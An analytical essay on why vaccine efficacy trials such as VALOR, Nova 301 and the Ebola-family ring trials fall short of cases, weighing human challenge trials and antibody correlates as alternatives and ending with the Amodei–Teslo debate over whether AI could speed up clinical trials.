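When very few vaccinated people fall ill, the efficacy estimate is imprecise, so its lower bound can miss a low threshold even if the estimate itself is high. The four cases in VALOR's vaccine group account for nearly 80% of the variance in its main result. One more or one fewer case in that group would have moved the estimate by about seven percentage points. With three times as many cases in the same proportion, 12 to 45, the lower bound would have been close to 50%.

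Even if the vaccine's true efficacy is 73.2%, a trial with 19 cases would clear the 20% threshold only about 41% of the time. A trial of a vaccine with 70% efficacy needs about 50 cases for a 90% chance of success, by the same method that gave 150 for a COVID-19 vaccine with 60% efficacy. VALOR probably had fewer than 25 cases.

### Why Pfizer and Valneva could not easily find more cases

Pfizer and Valneva attributed the miss to fewer Lyme cases than they had anticipated (Fierce Biotech, *Pfizer, Valneva blame low Lyme cases for phase 3 vaccine fail*). Only an estimated one in 315 placebo recipients became a case during the main counting period, even though the trial had recruited people with unusually high exposure to ticks.

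VALOR also lost participants in 2023, when the companies removed half of the people then enrolled after discovering breaches of good clinical practice at US sites run by an outside contractor. The registry entry lists 12,547 people enrolled, about 3,100 more than the trial kept. If those people had remained in addition to the 9,437 and had fallen ill at the same rate, the main analysis would have had about 25 cases. A vaccine with 73% efficacy would then have passed about 56% of the time instead of 41%, a useful improvement, but the trial would still have been badly short of cases. The companies might also have recruited fewer people later if they had not needed to replace the ones they lost.

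Enrolling more people at the last minute would not have helped. Participants received their first three doses over five to nine months and the fourth about a year later, shortly before their second Lyme season. The earliest a new recruit could become a case in the main analysis was about 18 months after the first injection, compared with 42 days in Moderna's COVID-19 trial. A sponsor that notices a quiet Lyme season is therefore too late to recruit for the next one.

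Following the existing participants through another season was more promising. If that had produced 19 more cases, the combined result would have cleared 20% with up to six of them in the vaccine group, and a vaccine with 73% efficacy would have six or fewer about nine times in ten. This calculation is somewhat generous, because a second attempt at the main analysis would normally need a stricter threshold and protection might have faded by then. The companies had planned to follow only some participants for a third season.

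Waiting would also have been expensive for Valneva. The company reported €85.2 million in cash at the end of September, which it expected to last until Pfizer made the first payments tied to the Lyme vaccine's progress (Valneva, 2026).

### Filing on weaker evidence

Pfizer decided to seek approval anyway, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. If the vaccine did nothing, only about one trial in 100 would produce a split as favourable as 4 to 15. LYMErix, an earlier vaccine against the same bacterial protein, also prevented about three-quarters of cases in a trial of nearly 11,000 people, according to Vidal. The FDA licensed it in 1998, and its maker withdrew it in 2002 because sales collapsed. In October 2026, Pfizer presented data showing that VALOR participants with higher antibody levels had a lower risk of Lyme disease, although the strength of that evidence also depends on how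 many of them fell ill.

On the other hand, the companies had chosen the 20% threshold and the main analysis before they saw any results. A sponsor that can rely on whichever of two analyses passes has two chances of success. The extra chance was small here because the two analyses shared nearly all their cases, but if a regulator accepts it, other sponsors may ask for the same treatment. The interval is also too wide to be much use to a health ministry. The data are compatible with efficacy of either 25% or 90%, and a ministry might pay for four doses per person at 90% but refuse at 25%.

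In Fierce Biotech's *Valneva CEO on Pfizer-partnered Lyme vaccine* (2026), Valneva's chief executive, Thomas Lingelbach, called the vaccine's regulatory future "a matter of negotiation" and hoped that the FDA would be flexible. The European Medicines Agency moved first, accepting the application for review on 14 August 2026 (Pfizer and Valneva, 2026). Its expert committee is due to give a verdict in 2027, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer eyes Europe first for Lyme vaccine as prevalence rises in US*. By late November the companies had also filed in Canada, but they were still discussing a planned US application with the FDA.

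### Following norovirus across hemispheres

Moderna has instead kept its norovirus vaccine trial going. Norovirus causes vomiting and diarrhoea and tends to spread in winter, so a sponsor that records too few cases in one hemisphere can try the other about six months later. The trial, Nova 301, started in the Northern Hemisphere in September 2024. Moderna aimed to recruit 25,000 adults, 20,000 of them aged 60 or over, and to count cases of moderate to severe norovirus illness.

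| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Enrolment begins for the northern season |
| February 2025 | The FDA halts the trial after a participant develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder |
| By May 2025 | The FDA lifts the hold |
| 2025 southern season | Moderna looks for cases in the Southern Hemisphere but does not find enough |
| 2025–26 northern season | Moderna enrols people for a second northern winter |
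| July 2026 | Moderna reports that an interim analysis missed the criteria for early success |
| Winter 2026–27 | Moderna plans to add another group of participants |

Fierce Biotech's *Moderna's phase 3 norovirus study heads north again* covers the trial up to the second northern season. By July 2026, the trial had enrolled nearly 38,000 people, about 50% more than its original target, according to BioSpace (2026). Moderna had extended the trial, enlarged it and moved it to a different hemisphere, but still had no result.

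Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, told investors that cases had been slow to arrive, partly because an unusual set of norovirus strains had caused an outbreak in the trial's first season. His explanation suggests that the protocol counts only illnesses from the three strains the vaccine targets, since an outbreak of other strains would then leave the trial short of cases. If the protocol counted every strain, the outbreak would add cases but lower the estimated efficacy. Suppose a vaccine prevents 80% of illness from the strains it targets and none from the rest, and the two kinds are equally common. For every 100 cases in the placebo group, the vaccine group would have 10 from the targeted strains and 50 from the others, and the estimated efficacy would be 40%.

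### What a missed interim analysis reveals

Moderna announced only that the trial remained blinded and that the result, in the words of CIDRAP's *No early success for Moderna’s norovirus vaccine in phase 3 trial*, "did not meet statistical criteria for early success". Either a good vaccine with few cases or a mediocre vaccine with many could produce that result. Outsiders don't know how many cases the analysis included, and Moderna had not published its statistical plan.

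Pfizer's COVID-19 plan shows roughly how much the missing number matters. At 32 cases, a vaccine with 80% efficacy would have passed 72% of the time, and one with 60% efficacy only 15% of the time. If an outsider had thought those two efficacies equally likely, a miss at 32 cases would have lowered the probability of 80% from one in two to about one in four, which is discouraging but far from conclusive. If the vaccine had still not passed after the planned look at 120 cases, the outsider could have practically ruled out 80%, because a vaccine that good would almost always have passed by then. A vaccine with 60% efficacy would have missed every look up to that point about a third of the time.

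Nova 301's thresholds are probably different, but the same problem applies. Without the number of cases at the interim analysis, nobody outside the trial can tell whether it needs more data or the vaccine is not very good. Hoge's remark that the trial needs more cases does not settle the question, since that would be true after any interim analysis that fell short of its threshold. The decision to continue doesn't settle it either. If the plan has a rule for stopping a hopeless trial, the result presumably did not trigger it, but a vaccine can be far from hopeless and still fail at the end.

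Hoge compared the trial to influenza vaccine trials, which often need several seasons to accumulate enough cases. The comparison is fair, but each added season delays Moderna by most of a year. The trial's next chance of a result will come more than two years after it began.

### Uganda: a trial in four days, an outbreak of 14 cases

Outbreaks of Sudan virus can end before investigators have recruited anyone. In outbreaks before 2025, the virus killed between 41% and 100% of the people who developed the disease, and no licensed vaccine protects against it. IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer, began working on a single-dose candidate in 2018 and later tested its safety in a small US trial.

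Uganda declared an outbreak on 30 January 2025, after confirming that a health worker who died in Kampala had been infected. On 3 February, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a ring vaccination trial, which recruits the contacts of infected people. IAVI (2025) attributes that speed to preparation. The doses were already in Uganda, the protocol was ready, and ethics committees and the government had given their approval.

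The investigators formed at least 17 rings, but the trial did not produce an efficacy result. The outbreak had only 14 cases, including any that occurred before the trial began. The last patient tested negative on 14 March, and Uganda declared the outbreak over on 26 April.

In the 2015 Ebola trial in Guinea, seven of the 42 rings assigned to delayed vaccination, or one in six, had cases from the tenth day onwards. If the Ugandan investigators had split 17 rings about evenly between immediate and delayed vaccination, and the disease had spread at the same rate, they could have expected one or two affected rings. Even with a perfect vaccine, they would have needed at least five affected rings, all in the delayed group, to rule out chance at the usual 2.5% level. At Guinea's rate, that would take about 60 rings in total.

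The response aimed to end the outbreak, and investigators can't form more rings when there are no more patients. They could continue the trial in the next outbreak, as the Marburg design allows, and keep any evidence from the first. But the 2025 outbreak was only Uganda's sixth of the disease, so a trial that needed several outbreaks of this size could take many years.

Preparation still matters for a disease like this. If the investigators had needed six weeks to import the vaccine and obtain approvals, they would have started at about the time the last patient recovered. Because they started within four days, they might have obtained a result if the outbreak had grown.

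### Congo: more than 12,000 cases

In May 2026, health officials declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola virus, in eastern Congo. It became the country's deadliest Ebola outbreak. By the end of November, the authorities had recorded 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to AFP figures published by Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Humanitarian workers thought the true toll could be much higher.

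No vaccine against Bundibugyo virus existed, but researchers soon had two candidates to test. One was Ervebo, which protects against the more common Zaire species of Ebola virus. Laboratory and animal studies suggested it might also partly protect against Bundibugyo. The University of Oxford designed the other for the outbreak, using the same technology as its COVID-19 vaccine.

| | Uganda: IAVI's vaccine | Congo: Ervebo | Congo: Oxford's vaccine |
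|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine's status when the outbreak was declared | Early safety trial finished, doses in the country | In use against a different Ebola virus | Not yet tested in people |
| Outbreak declared | 30 January 2025 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| First dose in an efficacy trial | 3 February 2025 | October 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Wait | 4 days | About five months | About six months |

The Ervebo trial is called TUMAINI, Swahili for "hope". Congolese researchers lead it, and their country's National Institute for Biomedical Research manages it with support from WHO. The researchers recruit rings of people exposed to confirmed patients and can vaccinate them between one and 21 days after exposure, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. It is a platform trial, so the investigators can add other vaccines without setting up a new trial for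 each.

TUMAINI mainly tests whether Ervebo reduces severe disease and death, rather than whether it prevents every infection. This suits people vaccinated after exposure, because some will already be infected, and a vaccine given too late to prevent illness might still save their lives. Counting only severe outcomes leaves fewer events to analyze. The Congo epidemic could still produce enough, because about half of patients are dying, but Uganda's outbreak had four deaths, too few for such a trial.

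Oxford's trial began in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province and the centre of the epidemic. It also focuses on contacts of confirmed patients and people at high risk of infection.

### What held up the Congo trials?

A shortage of cases cannot explain the delay. The official count rose by about 9,300 between 22 July and the end of November. Some of that increase may reflect differences in counting, since the July figure covered only confirmed cases, but a trial that captured one in 60 of those illnesses would have had more than 150 cases. The authorities recorded an average of about 70 cases a day, so a single day's patients could in principle have supplied the 60 rings, a number Uganda never came close to reaching.

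Designing and making the Oxford vaccine took little of the time. The researchers went from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks, and the Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, as The Nation Thailand (2026) reported. The first volunteer received an injection in July, when the official count was 2,905 confirmed cases. The efficacy trial began four months later, by which time the count had more than quadrupled.

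Most of those four months probably went to early safety testing and review. The Oxford team planned to monitor its first volunteers' side effects and immune responses over several months. CEPI, which funded the work, said it would support late-stage trials if the early results were satisfactory. WHO's advisory groups did not review the vaccine until October, the month TUMAINI began. Each step had a purpose, because investigators were about to give a new vaccine to healthy people in a place with few doctors, but the steps came one after another while the epidemic grew.

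Ervebo's five-month wait is harder to explain, because the vaccine already had a safety record from earlier outbreaks and so did not need a first trial in people. Scientists may have wanted stronger evidence that it could work against a different virus before offering it to exposed people, who might wrongly think they were protected. The investigators may also have lacked an approved protocol and a trained trial team, both of which Uganda had ready. Neither the WHO briefing that Yeni Şafak reported nor the coverage of the November launch gives a reason, so these explanations are guesses. The protocol's drafting history and the dates of the ethics and regulatory approvals would show which is right.

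The comparison with Uganda is also a little unfair to the Oxford team. IAVI had spent about seven years on its vaccine before the four-day start, while Oxford's had not yet reached human testing when the Congo outbreak began. Sponsors cannot skip this work, but they can do much of it before an outbreak if they prepare for the right virus.

Conditions in eastern Congo made both trials harder. The region is remote, and armed groups and others have attacked health workers there. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reported that in late November, new cases were still appearing among people whom nobody had been monitoring. This is a serious problem for a ring trial, because if health workers don't know that a woman has been exposed, they can't enrol her before she falls ill, and her case doesn't count toward the trial's total.

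In the first days of TUMAINI, investigators vaccinated four people and set up two rings. Meg Doherty, WHO's director of science for health, expected results to take several months, even though people from the community were already coming to the trial site and asking to join.

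## Getting an answer without waiting for natural infections

A sponsor that cannot find enough natural infections can run a human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect consenting volunteers, or measure an immune response that predicts protection, such as antibody levels. A challenge trial avoids the wait because doctors choose the day of infection. Comparing antibody levels requires no new cases, but scientists must already know from earlier cases how those levels relate to protection.

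### The proposal of March 2020

At the end of March 2020, four months before the first large US trials began, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed replacing Phase 3 with a challenge trial and a separate safety study. Their plan had four steps:

1. Investigators give small groups of unvaccinated volunteers increasing doses of the virus, until a dose infects most of them without making them sicker than natural infection would.
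2. They randomly assign about 100 new volunteers to vaccine or placebo, wait for immunity to develop and expose everyone to that dose.
3. They keep the volunteers in isolation, take throat swabs at least daily and compare infections, the amount of virus or the time to first symptoms.
4. If the vaccine works, they give it to at least 3,000 people in a placebo-controlled field study, mainly to look for short-term side effects.

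The challenge volunteers would be healthy people aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was spreading, while the field study would include older people and those with other illnesses. Eyal and colleagues also wanted investigators to infect volunteers in small batches, because some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had made the disease worse in animals. In a challenge trial, investigators could detect that danger after harming a few people, whereas a Phase 3 trial might have vaccinated thousands before it became apparent.

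### Is it right to infect volunteers?

Eyal and colleagues argued that adults may accept a risk for other people's benefit, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. They thought the added risk to challenge volunteers would be low, since many would catch the virus anyway and the trial would guarantee them good care. They weighed that risk against the many thousands of deaths they expected from each week's delay in rolling out a vaccine.

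Critics doubted that the benefits were large enough or the risks well enough understood. NHS's *Are SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Trials Ethical?* summarises one such argument from *JAMA Internal Medicine*: sponsors had alternatives, no treatment could rescue a volunteer who became seriously ill, nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, and the payments were suspiciously high. Evans (2020) argued in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that there had to be a realistic expectation, not just a possibility, that a successful trial would lead to a faster vaccine.

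Evans's point matters because an early efficacy result doesn't save lives if the company is still waiting for safety data or building a factory. The claim that volunteers would catch the virus anyway was plausible in March 2020, but it was weaker a year later, when young British adults could expect a vaccine within months. Deliberate infection then exposed them to a risk they might have avoided.

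### A strain, a dose and isolation rooms

Britain was the only country to set up and run a challenge study during the pandemic, according to *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a 2025 meeting report. The company hVIVO had isolated a suitable virus by about June 2020, The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported. In October the government awarded hVIVO a £16.3 million contract to manufacture the virus and run a study to find the dose, according to the procurement site Contracts Finder (2021). The contract also reserved three slots for testing vaccines.

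The UK government hoped to start in January 2021 and have results by May, according to Reuters' *UK backs COVID-19 vaccine trials that infect volunteers* (2020). Ethics review lasted from December to February. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that the first volunteer entered the study on 6 March 2021 and the last on 8 July.

*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, by Killingley, Mann and colleagues, reports a study that deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus but did not test a vaccine. Staff at the Royal Free Hospital in London put drops containing a low dose of an early strain into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29. The volunteers stayed for at least 14 days in rooms with lowered air pressure, which keeps contaminated air from escaping.

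The investigators began with three people, then added seven. They planned to give these ten the antiviral drug remdesivir as soon as two swabs in a row were positive, and six met that condition. An independent committee then judged this precaution unnecessary, and 26 more volunteers followed in groups of three, seven, seven and nine.

Two of the 36 volunteers turned out to have had antibodies before they received the virus. Eighteen of the other 34 (53%) became infected, which was within the target range of 50% to 70%. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, and none had a serious adverse event. Twelve had a disturbed sense of smell during quarantine, and five still did after six months.

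These results are reassuring about the most common outcomes of infection in carefully chosen young people. But with only 18 infections, the absence of serious events is statistically compatible with a true risk as high as 15%. Hospital and death records of young adults who had caught the virus naturally provided much stronger evidence that the risk was low. The study's ethics remained controversial, and Chiu and Hampshire (2025) were still defending them four years later in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*.

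### Could a challenge trial have beaten Pfizer?

The British study took 138 days from the contract to the first volunteer and another 124 days to the last. If the government had signed the contract on 31 March 2020, the day Eyal and colleagues published their proposal, and the study had kept the same pace, the first infection would have come in mid-August and the last in mid-December, after Pfizer announced its efficacy result on 9 November.

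A more determined effort could have been faster. Six of the first ten volunteers became infected, so the investigators had a usable dose after two groups. At about 19 days per group, they would have known this by late September, and they could have vaccinated the next volunteers while they waited. With 50 isolation rooms, they could have tested 100 people in two groups and finished around the end of October.

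That schedule beats Pfizer by about a week, but it assumes nothing goes wrong and the virus is ready on time. In reality, about eight and a half months passed between the isolation of the virus and the first British volunteer. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH group weighs role of human challenge studies for SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development* (2020), members of a US National Institutes of Health working group expected a robust challenge model to take one to two years and concluded that large randomised trials were the fastest way forward.

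The length of a trial depends as much on the number of rooms as on the speed of the virus. The largest British group had nine people. At that size, testing 100 volunteers would have taken 12 groups and about seven and a half months.

Whether 100 volunteers would be enough depends on the vaccine's efficacy. At the British infection rate, about 27 of 50 placebo recipients would become infected. If the vaccine had 95% efficacy, one or two of 50 vaccinated people would become infected, and a trial with about 45 volunteers would probably be enough to show that efficacy exceeded 30%. If the vaccine had 60% efficacy, a trial would need roughly 310 volunteers for a 90% chance of showing this, and a trial with 100 would succeed a little less than half the time. Comparing the amount of virus in each person's throat uses more information than counting infections and could reduce the number of volunteers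 needed, but a regulator would have to accept that measure.

Pfizer's application also had to wait for safety follow-up. An earlier efficacy result would therefore have brought authorisation forward only if the field study had also started earlier or the FDA had accepted a shorter follow-up.

### What healthy young volunteers cannot show

A challenge trial would have excluded older people, whom governments most wanted to protect. Levine, Abdullah and colleagues (2020), in *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group*, warned that efficacy in healthy young adults cannot by itself predict efficacy in elderly or high-risk people. Eyal and colleagues proposed to fill this gap by comparing antibody levels in the two age groups, but this required knowing what antibody level protects, which scientists did not know in 2020.

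A challenge trial also cannot measure protection against severe disease, because investigators choose volunteers and doses to avoid it. It cannot detect rare side effects either. If 50 people receive the vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 17. That limit would be about one in 1,000 for the field study of 3,000 vaccinated people, and it was about one in 3,200 for Pfizer's application.

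Results from one group of young adults may not apply to another. In Thailand, investigators gave five volunteers a weakened dengue virus that they expected to cause little more than a rash. Four developed an illness consistent with dengue, possibly because earlier infections with related viruses had primed their immune systems. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* describes both this case and a safer use of challenge trials. In an American study, people who had received an experimental dengue vaccine became sicker after deliberate infection than unvaccinated volunteers. A company that learns this from a small trial can change or drop the vaccine before thousands of people receive it.

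COVID-19 challenge trials became harder once most people had some immunity. In *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) raised the dose in steps to try to infect half of a group of previously infected adults. If few unvaccinated volunteers become infected at any tolerable dose, a challenge trial runs short of cases, as a field trial does.

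### Four designs in simulation

*A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* compared a challenge trial with three field trials, all starting on 1 August 2020. Each field trial enrolled 30,000 people at 250 a day, gave two doses 28 days apart and waited another 28 days before counting infections. In the traditional trial, the observation period was 180 days for everyone. In the optimised trial, it could be anywhere from 30 to 180 days, chosen to suit the epidemic. The adaptive trial could stop at any of six monthly interim analyses. Every design then needed 120 days for the application and the FDA's review.

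For the challenge trial, the researchers assumed 250 volunteers, 200 of them vaccinated, and 14 days of observation after infection. A safety study of 5,000 people would run during the FDA's review. They did not know how long it would take to prepare the virus and the rooms, so they tried four set-up times between 30 and 120 days.

The table gives their results for a vaccine with 50% efficacy and a supply of 10 million doses a day after licensure. In the "behavioural" scenario, people reduce their contacts when deaths rise and resume them when deaths fall. In the "status quo" scenario, the restrictions of mid-2020 stay in place and the virus spreads slowly.

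| Design | Days to licensure | US deaths averted, behavioural | US deaths averted, status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional trial | 476 | 3,026 | 92 |
| Optimised trial | 326 to 380 | 10,955 | 134 |
| Adaptive trial | 246 to 306 | 25,924 | 250 |
| Challenge trial, 30-day set-up | 221 | 34,411 | 1,216 |
| Challenge trial, 60-day set-up | 251 | 24,598 | 950 |
| Challenge trial, 90-day set-up | 281 | 17,633 | 745 |
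| Challenge trial, 120-day set-up | 311 | 12,784 | 587 |

With a 30-day set-up, the challenge trial saves about 8,500 more lives than the adaptive trial in the behavioural scenario. With a 60-day set-up, it saves slightly fewer lives than the adaptive trial. The two are equal at about 55 days, far less than the 138 days that Britain needed even after isolating the virus. If the virus spreads slowly, the challenge trial saves more lives at every set-up time, because the field trials have to wait longer for infections. But a slow epidemic leaves fewer deaths to prevent, so the advantage is at most about 1,000 lives.

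The ranking also depends on set-up time. The researchers counted none for the field trials because several were about to begin. They estimated that if both kinds of trial needed two months to prepare, the challenge trial would lead to a licence two months sooner. This is a good reason to prepare rooms and procedures before a pandemic. Such preparation does not help much with a new virus, because investigators still have to manufacture and test it.

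The researchers' assumption that the virus would infect 90% of unvaccinated volunteers was also too favourable to the challenge trial, because the British dose infected 53%. At the lower rate, 250 volunteers would still almost always be enough to show that a vaccine with 50% efficacy had some effect. However, the chance of showing that its efficacy exceeded 30% would fall from about 96% to less than half.

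The real trials were faster than any of the simulated ones. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, 132 days after the simulated start date, including the three weeks it took to decide on the application. Compared with what the researchers had assumed, Pfizer enrolled people faster, started counting cases three weeks earlier after the second dose and had a much more effective vaccine. Even with a 30-day set-up, the simulated challenge trial would have finished its observations on 10 November, the day after Pfizer's announcement. The safety study would have taken another 106 days, until late February, unless it had started before the challenge results were ready.

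### Learning what an antibody level means

Measuring antibodies is much quicker than counting illnesses, because most vaccinated people produce antibodies within weeks. To find out whether antibodies predict protection, investigators take blood from participants in an efficacy trial soon after vaccination and freeze it. Months later, they test the samples from vaccinated people who fell ill and from a random selection of those who stayed well.

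The antibody is a correlate of risk if the people who fell ill had lower levels of it than those who did not. It is a correlate of protection if it also predicts how effective the vaccine is. Janes, Gao and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *A Population-Based HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trial Design* and regard neutralising antibodies, which stop a virus from infecting cells, as an established correlate of protection for many COVID-19 vaccines.

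*Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* reports that in Moderna's trial, the vaccine's estimated efficacy was 93% among recipients with an antibody level of 100 international units per millilitre and 97% among those with 1,000. A tenfold higher antibody level therefore went with a drop in risk from about 7% to about 3% of a placebo recipient's.

This association could mislead, because people who produce many antibodies may also be younger and healthier, and might have avoided illness for other reasons. The same paper examined a trial in which investigators randomly gave some participants laboratory-made antibodies instead of a vaccine. Participants with higher antibody levels were better protected in that trial too, which is good evidence that the antibodies themselves prevent disease.

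To identify a correlate, investigators need vaccinated people who become infected, and a very good vaccine leaves few of them. Janes and colleagues plan for at least 30 infections in the vaccine group, although scientists have found strong correlates with fewer. In a trial with equal groups, reaching 30 vaccine-group cases takes 105 total cases if the vaccine has 60% efficacy and 630 if it has 95%. About 12 total cases can be enough to show that a vaccine with 95% efficacy works, so identifying a correlate takes roughly 50 times as many. Pfizer's trial had far fewer than 30 vaccine-group cases in November 2020 but more than 30 by the following March.

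Challenge trials also need more participants when a vaccine is more effective. At the British infection rate, investigators would have to vaccinate about 140 people and expose them to the virus to get 30 infections if the vaccine were 60% effective, and more than 1,100 if it were 95% effective.

Developers therefore usually have to show that the first vaccine against a new disease prevents illness. In June 2020, the FDA told COVID-19 vaccine developers to seek direct evidence of efficacy, because nobody yet knew which immune response would predict protection.

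### Comparing antibodies instead of counting cases

Once one vaccine has proven efficacy, investigators can evaluate another by immunobridging. They give some people the new vaccine and others the proven one, then compare antibody levels about a month after the last dose. They usually compare geometric means, which keep a few very high values from dominating the average. A common requirement is that the lower confidence bound for the ratio of the new vaccine's mean to the proven vaccine's mean exceeds 0.67.

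Suppose the two vaccines produce equal levels on average and the natural logarithms of individual levels have a standard deviation of 1, a plausible amount of variation. Then about 130 people in each group give a 90% chance of meeting that requirement. None of the 260 has to fall ill, so the calculation does not depend on the infection rate, the season or government restrictions.

Regulators used this method to authorize COVID-19 vaccines for children. Pfizer compared children aged 5 to 11, who received a third of the adult dose, with people aged 16 to 25. The children's average antibody level was 1.04 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.18. The trial also recorded 3 cases among vaccinated children and 16 in a placebo group half the size, for an efficacy of about 91%. The cases supported the antibody result but were too few to estimate efficacy precisely.

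Valneva, Pfizer's partner on the Lyme vaccine, bridged its COVID-19 vaccine to one made by another company, AstraZeneca. Valneva's vaccine contained whole inactivated virus, while AstraZeneca's used a harmless virus to carry a gene into cells. In a trial of about 4,000 adults, Valneva's vaccine produced an average neutralising antibody level 1.39 times as high as AstraZeneca's, and Britain authorised it in April 2022.

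Valneva still took about six months to get results from that trial, longer than Pfizer took to get its first efficacy result in 2020. Bridging removed the wait for infections, but the company still had to recruit people, give them two doses, process thousands of blood samples and collect safety data. Bridging saves the most time when infections are scarce or when most people already have access to a vaccine, as in 2021.

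### When the prediction stops working

An antibody level that predicts protection against one strain may be a poor predictor of protection against the next. The Omicron variant, which spread around the world in late 2021, escaped most of the neutralising antibodies that the original vaccines produced. A test against the 2020 virus would still have shown high levels in people with little protection against infection. Investigators can repeat the test with the new strain, but they have to assume that the old relationship between antibody level and protection still holds.

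HIV varies much more. In trials of an infused antibody called VRC01, the neutralising strength of a person's blood predicted protection, but most of the viruses circulating among participants were resistant to the antibody. Janes and colleagues expect that people will need several antibodies with different targets.

The same antibody level can also correspond to different efficacy for different products. In *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies*, 100 units corresponded to 93% efficacy after Moderna's vaccine, but people given laboratory-made antibodies needed about 1,000 units for 92%. A vaccine also trains immune cells, which a blood test for neutralising antibodies does not measure. Antibody levels are therefore more reliable for comparing two similar vaccines than for comparing an injection with a nasal spray that acts mainly in the nose and throat.

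How well antibody levels predict protection also depends on the outcome. Antibody levels fall within months of vaccination, and protection against mild illness declines with them, but protection against severe COVID-19 lasts longer. A regulator who relied on antibodies alone could wrongly conclude that a vaccine no longer keeps people out of hospital. Measuring antibodies also can't detect rare side effects, however well it predicts efficacy.

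### What regulators accept now

In 2025, FDA leaders called for placebo-controlled trials of COVID-19 vaccines in healthy people under 65, but they still let companies rely on antibody data for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at higher risk of severe illness.

A serious argument for requiring more than antibody data is that most healthy adults have already had the virus, and a rise in antibodies does not show how much illness another dose prevents in someone with that much immunity. But if another dose is about 50% effective, a trial needs about 400 cases to show reliably that efficacy exceeds the old 30% floor. By the time that many people have fallen ill, the manufacturer may have updated the vaccine for a newer strain. It would then need antibody data to apply the trial's result to the vaccine it sells.

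Regulators have sometimes accepted an antibody measure without an efficacy trial. In November 2023, the FDA approved Ixchiq, Valneva's vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, although no earlier vaccine existed to compare it with. The approval relied on an antibody threshold derived partly from experiments in which scientists gave monkeys antibodies from vaccinated people and then infected them. The FDA required Valneva to confirm the benefit later. It approved a second chikungunya vaccine on antibody evidence in February 2025, but that August it suspended Ixchiq's licence after reports of serious side effects. The suspension does not show that the antibody measure was wrong, but it does show that regulators still have to assess safety when they get a quick answer about efficacy.

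Challenge trials have a smaller role. At the dengue symposium, whose proceedings appeared in January 2026, three regulatory experts agreed that challenge trials could not yet replace large field trials for dengue. Their concerns included the trials' use of weakened viruses and artificial routes of infection, and their inability to detect rare harms. The experts were willing to consider challenge results alongside field data. Regulators have sometimes gone further, as when the FDA licensed an oral cholera vaccine in 2016 based on a challenge trial. Doctors can treat cholera reliably, which made that trial much easier to justify than one with a new coronavirus.

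Neither substitute was available for Bundibugyo virus when the Congo epidemic began in 2026. The disease kills about half of the patients there, so investigators could not ethically infect volunteers. They could not use an antibody comparison either, because no vaccine had proven efficacy against the virus.

HIV researchers plan to identify a correlate from the start. Janes and colleagues propose giving the vaccine to two women for every one on placebo, which increases the number of infections in the vaccine group. If the vaccine has 60% efficacy and 1.5% of the placebo group becomes infected each year, the trial needs 68 infections, about 31 of them among vaccinated women. It would enrol 10,067 women and last about 30 months, including 12 months for the vaccination course. The investigators could then use antibody levels to improve the vaccine, and would start a Phase 3 trial once its predicted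 efficacy reached about 70%. They do not expect a vaccine to be ready for the first of these trials for at least five years.

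## Judging which steps greater intelligence could shorten

The HIV researchers expect years of trials even if their plan works. Some people in the AI industry think much more capable AI could make medical progress far faster than that, and in February 2026 this idea led to a public argument about clinical trials.

### The argument between Amodei and Teslo

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that within a few years AI could amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Fortune (2026) reported that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't spending more on computing power if that was true, Amodei answered that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. He gave medicine as one example of why the revenue might come late. AI might invent a cure quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it, get it past regulators and deliver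 it.

Patel said that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei said he had made the same point in an earlier essay, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose that trials took a year.

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, soon published a reply, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, although Patel says it in the published transcript. Her criticism still applies to Amodei, because he had used a similar figure in his 2024 essay.

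Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so investigators need huge studies to measure the benefit, and regulators face difficult trade-offs. He also blamed bureaucracy for unnecessary delays. Drugs that work very well get through faster, he wrote, citing Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thought two months would "arguably" have been enough.

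Amodei expects some waiting to remain even with advanced AI. He names five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, missing data, inherent unpredictability, human institutions and the laws of physics. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten years, but is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. A year per drug is compatible with his forecast if companies develop many drugs at once and each needs only a few attempts. He expects AI to loosen some of the limits over time, for example by improving the trial system.

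Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But investigators would still have to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcomes that show whether the drug works.

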